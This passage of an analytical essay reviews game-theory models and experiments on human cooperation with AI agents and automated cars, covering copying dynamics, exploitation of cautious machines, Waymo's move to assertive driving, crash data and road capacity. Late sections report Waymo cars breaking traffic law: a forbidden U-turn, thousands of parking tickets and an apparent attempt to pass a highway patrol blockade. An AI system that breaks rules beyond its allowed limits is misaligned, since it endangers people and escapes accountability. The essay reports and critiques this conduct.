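where d is how much better off the other is. The number β is the intensity of selection, or how strongly payoffs guide copying. Take a payoff difference of 1. At β = 0.1, people copy a better-off individual 52% of the time and a worse-off one 48% of the time, so they copy almost at random. At β = 1 the figures are 73% and 27%, and at β = 5 they are 99.3% and 0.7%.

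Samaritans don't change the gain from refusing, which stays at c. They do give refusers more helpers to copy, and they never start refusing themselves. Suppose that nearly all the people already help. The few refusers then almost always look at a helper, and copy it with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)). Helpers can learn to refuse only from other people, who make up 1 − α of the population, but when they see a refuser they copy it with the higher probability 1/(1 + e^(−βc)). Refusing dies out if the first effect is stronger, which happens when

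α > 1 − e^(−βc).

Below that share, Booker and colleagues' equation for large populations implies that the fraction of people who help settles at α/[(1 − α)(e^(βc) − 1)]. The table gives the results for c = 1.

| Intensity of selection | People who help at α = 0.05 | At α = 0.3 | At α = 0.5 | Share at which everyone helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| β = 1 | 3% | 25% | 58% | 63% |
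| β = 5 | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

When selection is weak, Samaritans work like a committed minority and a tenth of the population is enough, but when selection is strong they have almost no effect, even at half the population. If people never copied AI agents, every figure for human helping in the table would be zero. Hintze and Adami studied this case, so the two papers agree about the incentives but differ in whom people can copy.

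Discriminatory agents influence others only through payoffs, because each behaves as its partner does and so nobody can learn a different behaviour from it. Helpers receive b from a fraction α of those they meet and refusers don't, so helping yields αb − c more than refusing. Helping therefore has the higher payoff once α exceeds c/b, however strong selection is. For b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is again one third. At these values, Samaritans need a smaller share than discriminatory agents if β is below about 0.4, and a larger one if it is above.

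If no person helps at the start, discriminatory agents don't help either, so people have no helping to imitate. Samaritans give people a first example, so a population might need both kinds of agent.

It is hard to say which intensity of selection fits real people, because it depends on the size of the stakes and on how easily people can see one another's results. Drivers rarely learn how much time another driver saved, whereas competing sellers may watch one another's profits closely. There is also little evidence on whether people copy AI agents' cooperation. In the tangram experiment by Chen and colleagues, people did adopt the agents' wording, but they gave up nothing by doing so.

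### Refusing unfair offers

The bargaining model in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* shows the same two routes more clearly, because proposers and receivers have separate roles. A proposer offers a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money. Lenient receivers accept either offer, while strict ones reject the low offer, which leaves both sides with nothing. The model adds AI agents to a population of 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers.

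AI proposers that always offer half can influence others only by being copied, and they had no effect at the highest intensity of selection, β = 100. Strict AI receivers also change the proposers' incentives, because a low offer earns the proposer 0.9 only if the receiver accepts it, while a fair offer always earns 0.5. With either of these agents, human receivers have no reason to be strict, since lenient receivers never do worse. Discriminating AI proposers, a third kind of agent, give them a reason by offering half to strict receivers and 0.1 to lenient ones.

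At β = 0.1, a single strict AI receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. When people copy almost at random and new behaviour is very rare, one agent that never changes can eventually change everyone else's behaviour. But this result describes only the long run and doesn't show how long the change takes.

At β = 100, the paper reports that 58 strict receivers were needed, compared with 8 discriminating proposers. Both numbers look too low for such strong selection. By the model's payoffs, if no human receiver is strict, low offers stop being the better choice for proposers only when AI agents make up more than four ninths of the receivers, which takes more than 80 agents. Being strict benefits a receiver only when discriminating agents make up more than a fifth of the proposers, which takes more than 25. The required share is smaller for discriminating proposers than for strict receivers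 in both the paper's results and these calculations, so that ranking is more reliable than the reported numbers.

All these models keep the agents' rule fixed even when another rule would earn them more, although a company might well withdraw agents that do badly.

### One agent and many reputations

An agent that helps only those who help others has to know who they are. People often rely on reputation, but they may disagree about who deserves a good reputation. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is selfish. If Carla thinks well of Ben, she sees Ana's refusal as unjustified and may refuse to help Ana. Somebody else may then misread Carla's refusal in the same way. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma.

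*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) adds an AI agent to a simulated population of 100 people who hold private opinions of one another. People can help everyone, help no one, or help only those they think are good. The agent represents either a single system or many copies with the same opinions. The AI share is the fraction of a person's interactions that are with the agent. People judge the agent only by whether it helps. They never copy it, so it can influence them only through payoffs and reputations.

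Without the agent, human cooperation was close to zero under three of the four rules for judging people, even when the recipient of a favour gained much more than the helper lost. An agent that helped only those it judged good raised cooperation under all four. When people judged leniently, for example by thinking badly only of those who refused to help a good person, a small share of interactions with the agent was enough. Under stricter rules, such as counting any help to a bad person as bad, the share had to be larger, and cooperation rose abruptly once it was large enough.

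An agent that helped everyone lowered human cooperation under two of the rules. This is probably because it rewarded refusers as much as helpers and replaced human partners who would have treated them differently. The effect was worse than in Hintze and Adami's study, where unconditional agents had no effect.

The successful agent worked because helpers gained better reputations than refusers and it rewarded them accordingly. It reduced disagreement about reputations under two of the rules but increased it under another. Once the agent was common enough, most people helped everyone and left it to the agent to refuse help to those who didn't. Cooperation would then depend on the agent, and if its operator changed the rule, few people would still be holding refusers to account. Anyone the agent misjudged would also get no help from any of its copies.

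### When the agents already do enough

Some public goods need only a certain number of contributors. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) studies a collective-risk game played in groups of six. Each member starts with 1 and can contribute 0.1 of it. If at least M members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

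A contribution now makes a difference only if exactly M − 1 others contribute, in which case it raises the contributor's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.9. Otherwise, the contributor loses 0.1 and achieves nothing. Contributing therefore raises the expected payoff if the chance that exactly M − 1 others contribute is above one in nine.

In a group of three simulated people and three AI agents, if three contributors are enough to reach the target (M = 3), agents that always contribute meet it by themselves, and the people lose their reason to contribute. If the agents never contribute, all three people must contribute to reach the target, and when the risk is high they contribute more than people in all-human groups. When five contributors are needed (M = 5), helpful agents increase human contributions because they make a difficult target achievable. The effect of a larger AI share therefore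 depends on how much of the target the agents meet by themselves.

Lower contributions from people are not necessarily bad, since the group still reaches its target and the people keep more of their money. But somebody has to pay for the agents' contributions, and the group may fail if those contributions stop. In the model's equations, either all the agents in a group contribute or none do, as might happen with copies of the same AI, so a group that relies on them can lose all their contributions at once.

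*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports an experiment in which groups of people succeeded more often when they delegated their decisions to agents, but the improvement was smaller when people and agents played together. Terrucha and colleagues report that groups of three people and three agents succeeded no more often than all-human groups, although the same kind of agent had done well in earlier groups. People in the mixed groups earned more on average, which suggests that they left more of the contributing to the agents. In the mixed groups that succeeded, people contributed more early in the game.

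### What people do with one agent in the group

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) ran a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The return on contributions was 1.5, and players saw only the group's total and their own earnings.

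The final sample had 236 people, 114 with the human label and 122 with the AI label. Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. The estimated gap between the two labels was only 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from about −3.8 to 3.0. Using an equivalence test they had not planned in advance, Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens. The interval is probably too narrow, because people in the same group influence one another, there were only about 80 groups, and the statistical model allows for differences between individuals but not between groups.

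The bot's strategy had no significant effect either. People contributed an estimated 2.8 tokens less when the bot matched the average, and 1.1 tokens more when it contributed nothing, than when it always contributed. These estimates control for the others' contributions in the previous round, which could hide part of the bot's influence, but the unadjusted averages for the three strategies also largely overlapped.

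The experiment tests whether a label puts people off cooperating, and it seems not to in a group with a human majority and anonymous contributions. It doesn't show that matching fails. With four players and a return of 1.5, a contributed token brings back 0.375 tokens. By the r/h formula, a bot that matches the average raises this to at most 0.5, so contributing still loses money. Matching would have needed a return of 3 to make contributing pay. People also couldn't easily copy the bot, because they never saw its individual choices.

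Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Letting people punish one another did not close the gap, but a combination of punishments and rewards did.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Low cooperation with a machine could mean that people don't trust it. The trust game can separate distrust from exploitation. The first player can either end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing. A second player who takes the 100 points already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain that choice.

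Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran an earlier American experiment again, with 600 people in Japan. Participants played either the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. In the trust game, 75% of American second players returned a human's trust but only 34% returned an AI agent's, compared with 66% and 56% in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated with humans more than with AI agents (49% against 36%), while Japanese participants cooperated with both about equally often (41% and 42%).

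The 10-point difference in the Japanese trust game was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from no exploitation to odds of returning trust that are only a third as high for AI agents as for humans. The difference between the two countries has better support, and it fits the guilt that participants reported. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants. The Japanese experiment took place in 2021, before most people had talked with a capable chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since.

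More recent agents can talk with their partners and make promises. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short exchange of messages each round. Some played only with people, and others only with language-model agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the common one.

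When people knew whether their partner was human, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with agents that always cooperated, and even less with selfish ones. They also broke promises to the always-cooperative agents more often than to the fair ones. The main results were the same when people didn't know whether their partner was human.

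This is evidence against relying on unconditional kindness, and it agrees with the American trust-game results. The reason for the fair agents' success is less clear. People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, as the fair agents did. But Wang and colleagues varied the agents' whole persona, including what they wrote, rather than promise-breaking alone. People who played with fair agents also expected other participants to cooperate more, which was the strongest predictor of their own cooperation. Advising agents to break promises would go well beyond this evidence.

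### The shares that experiments have covered

One partner in three was a bot in Mutzner and colleagues' groups, and three in five were bots in the mixed collective-risk groups. In the experiments of Karpus and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, people who met AI agents had no human partners. None of these experiments varied the AI share while keeping the agents' behaviour the same, and none covered shares below a quarter of the group, where most AI agents start, or groups in which several people faced an AI majority. Ezaki and colleagues did vary the share, from 25% to 75%, when people chose between two roads, which shows that such experiments are practical.

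A similar experiment could distinguish the two versions of the matching formula. In a group of five with a return of 3.5, a contributor would get back 88 cents per dollar if one agent copied a random person, and $1.17 if two agents each did so. If a single agent could match each person separately, as Hintze and Adami's formula assumes, the contributor would get back $1.40. People don't respond only to payoffs, but if the number of agents matters in the way these models predict, contributions should rise when a group goes from one agent to two.

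## Cautious AI drivers and the humans who take advantage of them

People who exploit a cooperative machine gain a few points in a laboratory game, but on the road they gain a place in the queue or the first turn at a crossing. If neither side gives way, there may be a crash. Game theorists model such contests with the hawk–dove game. *Altruism in groups* (2014) explains that Maynard Smith and Price introduced this game to study conflicts between animals. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the hawk–dove game is mathematically equivalent to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

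### When some drivers always give way

Suppose two drivers want the same gap in traffic, which is worth V to each of them. If only one presses on, that driver gains V and the other gains nothing. If both yield, each gets the gap half the time and averages V/2. If both press on, they clash, and one at random takes the gap while the other loses C, so each averages (V − C)/2. C is greater than V, so a driver who expects the other to press on does better to yield.

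If a fraction p of the drivers whom a person meets press on, pressing on earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and yielding earns (1 − p)V/2. The difference is

(V − pC)/2.

Pressing on is the better choice when p is below V/C and the worse one when p is above it. The population therefore settles at p = V/C, where both choices do equally well.

Now let AI agents that always yield make up a share α of the drivers, and suppose that humans can't tell which drivers are AI. Humans still gain by pressing on until the total fraction of aggressive drivers reaches V/C. Since only humans are aggressive, the aggressive fraction among them has to rise to

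(V/C)/(1 − α).

The table gives the results for V/C = 0.4.

| AI share | Humans who press on | All drivers who press on | Meetings that end in a clash | A human's chance of a clash per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 40% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 20% | 4% | 20% |

Until the agents' share reaches 0.6, their caution doesn't reduce the number of clashes, because humans become more aggressive by exactly enough to offset it. The same number of clashes is concentrated among fewer people. Above 0.6, every human is already pressing on, so total aggression falls as the agents' share grows. Both groups then do better, but humans gain more. At a share of 0.8, humans average 0.65V per meeting and agents 0.4V, compared with 0.3V for both at any share up to 0.6.

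More assertive agents would make humans less aggressive. If agents make up a share α of drivers and press on in a fraction a of their meetings, the aggressive fraction among humans becomes (V/C − αa)/(1 − α). Agents that press on 40% of the time, as humans did before, would leave human behaviour unchanged. If agents made up half of drivers and pressed on 60% of the time, the human figure would fall to 20%. The clash rate would still be 16%, so in this model the agents' assertiveness affects who backs down but not how often drivers clash.

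Humans fully offset the agents' caution only if they respond closely to payoffs. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (2012), simulated players could also imitate committed cooperators, and in many settings cooperation rose far above the 50% where it would otherwise have settled.

If humans could recognise the agents, they would press on against every one, since that earns V instead of V/2, and treat one another as before. Clashes would start to fall as soon as agents joined the population, reaching 13% of meetings at an agent share of 0.1. But the agents would lose every contest with a human, and at that share they would average 0.05V, compared with 0.37V for humans. An agent could deter humans by pressing on with a probability slightly above V/C, but it would have to be willing to clash.

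### A model of cut-ins

Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, works out how recognition could affect a busy road. A cut-in is a lane change into a gap so small that the car behind has to brake. Song models it as a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game. The leader is the human who wants to change lanes. They predict how the car behind will react, then choose the speed and steering that give the best balance of high speed, low effort and low danger of a collision over the next few seconds.

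Song assumes that human drivers are certain an automated car will brake, but expect a human driver to keep going at the same speed. The simulated driver therefore cuts in front of an automated car when the gap is at least 12 metres, but in front of a human only when it is at least about 23 metres.

The next step is to estimate how the cut-ins affect traffic on a two-kilometre road where cars change lanes along a 500-metre stretch. The number of cut-ins in front of automated cars depends on how many gaps are the right size and on α(1 − α), which is half the share of mixed meetings. Each cut-in disturbs the cars behind for 20 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for an ordinary lane change. Traffic then slows as if there were more cars on the road.

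At an AI share of 50%, the road's capacity falls by about 7%, from 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300. Capacity is lowest at a share of about 45% and exceeds its starting level only above about 85%. In a run with heavy traffic, the queue reached the start of the road after about 400 seconds instead of 600.

If cut-ins were the only influence, capacity would be lowest at exactly 50% automated cars and would return to its starting level only at 100%. The minimum probably comes earlier because Song's automated cars wait for larger gaps before changing lanes, so replacing a human driver with one also removes a little disturbance. If each replacement removes the same amount, capacity should recover fully at about twice the share at which it is lowest, or 90%, which is close to Song's 85%.

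The size of the loss is less certain than the shape of the curve. When Song varied the assumed disturbance from 5 to 25 seconds, the loss ranged from about 1% to about 9%. In the older theory that supplied the flow equations, the disturbance lasts only as long as the lane change itself, typically 2 to 4 seconds. The traffic calculation also uses minimum gaps of 10 and 30 metres instead of the game's results of 12 and 23, which makes cut-ins more common. Most importantly, the difference between the two kinds of gap follows from what Song assumes drivers believe, and whether real drivers believe it and act on it would need to be checked by observing them.

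### What drivers do around automated cars

Waymo publishes recordings of the traffic around its cars, so researchers can compare how people treat Waymo cars and human drivers on the same roads. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 in front of a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human drivers. When the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

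Real drivers seem to leave automated cars about a fifth less room than they leave other humans, whereas the driver in Song's model leaves them half as much. Real drivers also cut in front of other humans at distances that the modelled driver would have refused, though often at lower speeds. The most extreme cut-ins, which left less than 5 metres, were rarer in front of Waymo cars than in front of human drivers (9.1% against 14.4%).

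Alhuraish and colleagues give two possible explanations for the smaller gap. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may correctly judge that a smaller gap is safe because the car brakes reliably. The researchers also acknowledge that Waymo cars keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which may create the spaces that people use. Cars that cut in front of a Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins in front of humans. The researchers treat this larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, but it might account for part of the smaller gap, because a car that is pulling away needs less room.

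Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same recordings but reached a different conclusion. They classified 7,636 lane changes as cooperative or uncooperative, mainly by how quickly and sharply the driver moved across. By their count, humans were cooperative in 61% of lane changes in front of Waymo cars and 57% of those in front of other humans. If people were bullying the Waymo cars, they should have been less cooperative in front of them. When somebody moved in front of a Waymo car, it slowed down enough to count as cooperative in only 33% of cases, though human drivers did so even less often, in 26%.

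Chung and colleagues also estimated what each driver stood to gain or lose in every lane change. Very few cases had the structure of chicken, another name for the hawk–dove game: 4 from the point of view of the driver changing lanes and 54 from that of the driver behind. This is a reason to doubt that the game describes ordinary lane changes, most of which presented no dilemma. But the data include only completed lane changes, not attempts that failed because the other driver refused to yield. Chung and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of a method because the recordings contain inaccuracies.

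A field test in the Netherlands disguised an ordinary car as an automated one to separate the effect of people's beliefs about automated cars from the effect of how those cars drive, which observations of traffic can't do. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had the same professional driver approach 18 participants in the same way each time. In some runs the car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. Participants judged that they could safely pull out at a shorter distance in front of the disguised car than in front of the undisguised one. They also left less room after overtaking it, and came closer still when given favourable information about its driving.

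The label alone can therefore change behaviour, although it made almost no difference in the public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues. However, the test was small, and participants lowered a hand to indicate the last safe moment to pull out, rather than pulling out. Reactions also vary between people. Soni and colleagues cite a Chinese field test of ten drivers in which those who trusted automated cars followed them more closely, while sceptics kept further back.

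### Pedestrians who step out

Pedestrians usually wait for cars, partly because they risk far more than drivers in a collision. They have less reason to wait if they know that the car will stop. The post *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) imagines Manhattan and San Francisco in 2050, gridlocked even though every car drives itself. The post introduced a research article, published in a 2018 journal issue, that models crossing the street as a game of chicken. Because automated cars are designed to avoid risk, pedestrians could step out "with impunity", in the words of UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball taught. This might help make cities more pedestrian-friendly, but it would also slow the cars down and make people less willing to adopt them.

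Pedestrians can take advantage of an automated car's caution only if they recognise the car as automated, a point The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* attributes to Millard-Ball. As long as most cars have human drivers, a pedestrian who can't tell which are automated has good reason to wait. Marking automated cars could make pedestrians less likely to wait, even when the car won't yield. In the laboratory study *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), when a flashing icon identified a car as automated, participants crossed in front of it slightly more often even though it wasn't going to yield.

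Robotics researchers call a machine that keeps stopping for everybody a freezing robot. One proposed remedy is a small chance that the vehicle won't yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller based on this idea with 27 pedestrians, who each made 20 crossings. The pedestrian and the vehicle approach a point where their paths meet, and both can go fast or slow at each step. In the model, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but is never certain to. Once one yields, the other goes first.

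When a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time. The closer the two got, the more likely the pedestrian was to have yielded, much as the model predicted. The best fit implied that pedestrians would accept a delay of only about 3 seconds to avoid a collision, far less than anyone would accept to avoid being hit by a real car. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and a passenger could stop it at any time. There were three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved later said they had been deliberately testing the passenger.

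Soni and Fox didn't test a vehicle that always yields, so their experiment doesn't show how much better the threat works than always yielding. It does make it plausible that the threat would rarely have to be carried out. If going first saves 3 seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, a vehicle in the hawk–dove game only has to refuse to yield three times in a million to remove the gain from stepping out. Few people would accept a car with even that small a chance of deliberately driving at somebody. Soni and Fox suggest using more frequent but harmless penalties instead, such as coming uncomfortably close, though these would still be unpleasant for a pedestrian who was startled or frightened.

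### How Waymo's cars became more assertive

The early cars in Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, were very cautious. They came to a complete stop at stop signs, braked at minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line. In 2015, the project's leader, Chris Urmson, called them "a little more cautious than they need to be", as Groden (2015) reported in *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you*. In 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents, a human driver had rear-ended the Google car. Google was already teaching the cars to edge over a double yellow line to get past parked vehicles, and to creep forward at junctions so that other drivers could see where they were heading.

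The shift towards assertive driving was more noticeable by June 2025, when SFist, a San Francisco news site, described Waymo cars that began to roll forward at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, a product manager at Waymo, argued that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. He also said the more human behaviour had made the cars safer, though SFist did not have access to Waymo's data.

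By December 2025, Waymo was describing its aim as "confidently assertive" driving, Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, another product manager, said that this change had been necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger had avoided taking a Waymo downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, but she now found that Waymos handled downtown streets at least as well as an Uber driver.

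The two managers described delays and cars that other people couldn't predict, both of which result from departing from a convention. Neither gave exploitation as the main reason for Waymo's change. The change is therefore an example of the copying policy, in which the fleet adapts to human drivers while few automated cars are on the road. It may also make exploitation less rewarding, but nobody has published a comparison of cut-ins before and after it.

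Some of the human habits were illegal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it. They couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, regulations have allowed officers to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a November 2026 video in which a Waymo car came close to highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and apparently tried to pass them.

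Parking tickets have increased much more. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The fleet grew over the same period, and the most common offence was stopping in spaces meant for vehicles such as tour buses. The tickets are poor evidence of how assertively the cars drive, though they show a fleet repeating the same violation on a large scale. One stretch of road near Pier 39 accounted for 577 of the tickets.

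### The crash record

The most thorough independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, since companies must report minor incidents that most people wouldn't. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

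These figures cover 2021 to 2024, before the change that people noticed in 2025, so they can't settle whether assertive driving is safe. They are more useful for judging the cautious cars that came before. The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that other vehicles hit these cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers. If excessive caution had caused many people to run into the cars, such crashes should have been more common than for human drivers. The cars themselves ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

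Waymo's own comparison of crashes with injuries shows the same pattern. Waymo counts 57 front-to-rear crashes, 44% fewer than the 102 in its benchmark for human drivers. The reductions are much larger for crashes at junctions (96%) and with pedestrians (92%). As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's total but only a sixth of the human benchmark. Other drivers may still be misjudging when the cars will brake. The share would also be high if the cars seldom caused crashes themselves, because other people would then have caused most of the crashes that remained. This second explanation could also apply to the 12 accidents in 2015.

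In December 2025, Waymo was reporting 91% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, over 100 million driverless miles. This figure combines the years when its cars drove cautiously with the recent months when they drove more assertively, so even a large recent decline in safety could be hard to see. A useful test would compare crashes in the same city before and after each change in driving style.

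Crash counts also miss behaviour that forces someone else to prevent an accident. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University made this objection to the institute's study in an interview with ABC7 San Francisco for *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). His example of trouble the study leaves out was a traffic jam involving Waymo cars on 4 July. For assertive driving, more relevant examples would be pedestrians who have to hurry and drivers who have to brake.

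### When people expect a driver to break the rule

A car that copies human drivers will sometimes have to choose between what the law requires and what other people expect. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* distinguishes between what society thinks drivers ought to do, what they can be expected to do based on past behaviour, and what they could do to make the roads work better. For example, some people can be expected to drive drunk, but everybody ought to drive sober. The way people drive is therefore evidence of what others will predict, but it doesn't show that driving that way is right.

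The case for following human practice is strongest where the rules conflict. When a delivery lorry blocks the lane, a driver may have to either cross a double yellow line or hold up the traffic behind. Ludwick gives this as an example of a decision Waymo's cars now make as a human would. If the opposite lane is clear, going around the lorry harms nobody and is what the drivers behind expect.

The rolling start at a crosswalk is harder to defend, because it may suit the drivers waiting behind but puts the risk on the pedestrian. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian who spoke to Bindley, expected the strict driving Waymo cars were known for and was startled when one accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Behaviour that one person finds predictable can therefore surprise another, and the person the rule protects should count for more than the one who wants to save a second.

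The forbidden U-turn has neither excuse, because no other rule required it and nobody nearby depended on the car to make it. At a stop sign, many Californians slow down without fully stopping, and a driver behind may expect the car ahead to do the same. Waymo says its cars make a full stop. This briefly delays the people behind them, but drivers should leave enough room anyway for the car in front to stop where the law requires it.

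Breaking a rule also has wider effects when a company programs its whole fleet to do it. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in late 2026 and planned to have 20,000 within 14 months. The benefit of copying human drivers also shrinks as the AI share grows. Where the human habit is reasonable, as with the blocked lane, changing the law would let automated cars be both predictable and legal, whatever their share of traffic.

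## Following distance, road capacity and stop-and-go traffic

The gap a driver leaves to the car ahead also affects other drivers, because all the gaps together determine how many cars a road can carry. Traffic engineers usually measure spacing in time. A car's headway is the time from when the front bumper of the car ahead passes a point on the road to when its own front bumper does. Flow, the number of cars that pass per unit of time, is the inverse of the average headway, so an average headway of 1.8 seconds in a lane gives a flow of 3,600/1.8 = 2,000 cars per hour. A lane's capacity is the highest flow it can sustain.

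Headway consists of the time gap T that the driver leaves and the time that the car's own length takes to pass. Kesting, Treiber and colleagues, in *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, give a formula for capacity that is equivalent to

1/(T + l/v),

where v is the speed and l is the length of a car plus the distance that drivers leave when stationary. With their values of 1.5 seconds and 7 metres, a lane carries about 2,100 cars an hour at 120 km/h but only about 1,640 at 36 km/h. Slow traffic moves fewer cars even if everybody keeps the same time gap.

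Automated cars could increase road capacity by following more closely than people do, though many people already follow very closely. In dense traffic on German and Dutch motorways, the most common headway is about 0.9 seconds, close to a typical reaction time, and some drivers keep only 0.3 seconds. Kesting and colleagues suggest that people manage this by watching several cars ahead. The average headway is longer because other drivers leave much more room.

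### When close following pays

Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, modelled road capacity to study how drivers choose routes. In one of their two models, an automated car can follow closely behind any vehicle. In the other, it can do so only behind another automated car, for example because it needs a radio link to the car ahead. Human drivers keep their usual distance in both models.

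Let h be the usual headway and s the shorter one. If automated cars can follow any vehicle closely, the average headway is

αs + (1 − α)h.

If they can follow only one another closely, and the cars are in random order, a fraction α of all cars are automated and a fraction α of those have an automated car in front. The average headway is then

α²s + (1 − α²)h.

Lazar and colleagues measure spacing in metres of road, which is equivalent at a fixed speed. The table gives the capacity in cars an hour for headways of 1.8 and 0.9 seconds. In its last column, half of all cars always follow a car of their own kind and the rest are in random order, which is an assortment of 0.5.

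| AI share | Close behind any car | Close only behind automated cars | Close only behind automated cars, assortment 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 2,222 | 2,041 | 2,128 |
| 50% | 2,667 | 2,286 | 2,462 |
| 80% | 3,333 | 2,941 | 3,125 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

If automated cars can follow closely only behind other automated cars, the first 20% of them add just 41 cars an hour to capacity, while the last 20% add more than a thousand. When automated cars are rare, one seldom has another directly in front of it. This kind of close following therefore adds much capacity only when automated cars are common and can find one another, for instance in a reserved lane. Lazar and colleagues note that if cars actively rearrange themselves into platoons, or closely spaced lines, capacity falls between the values given by the two models.

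Early automated cars may reduce road capacity if they leave longer gaps behind human drivers than people do. Suppose human drivers keep 1.8 seconds behind any car, while automated cars keep 2.0 seconds behind human drivers and 0.9 seconds behind one another. If the cars are randomly mixed, capacity stays below its all-human level until the automated share reaches (2.0 − 1.8)/(2.0 − 0.9), or about 18%.

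Even a small gain in capacity can greatly reduce delays at rush hour. Kesting and colleagues simulated a single lane with a slip road, where demand rose to 1,880 cars an hour, more than the road could carry. Some cars used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap. The simulated system was designed to avoid jams. It followed any vehicle with a gap a third shorter than the human drivers', accelerated twice as hard and braked more gently. When 10% of cars had it, total delay halved, and at 30% no jam formed. By the paper's approximate formula, a 10% share raises capacity by only about 4% or 5%. But a queue grows for as long as demand exceeds capacity, so a slightly higher capacity makes the queue start later, stay shorter and clear sooner.

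The rate at which cars left an existing jam improved more slowly until automated cars made up about half the traffic. The automated cars could accelerate quickly, but they were often behind human drivers who didn't.

### How a small dip in speed becomes a jam

Dense traffic can come to a halt without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts late and has to brake a little harder, and this repeats from car to car until somebody stops. The cars at the front of the jam then pull away while others join at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car, and string unstable if they can grow.

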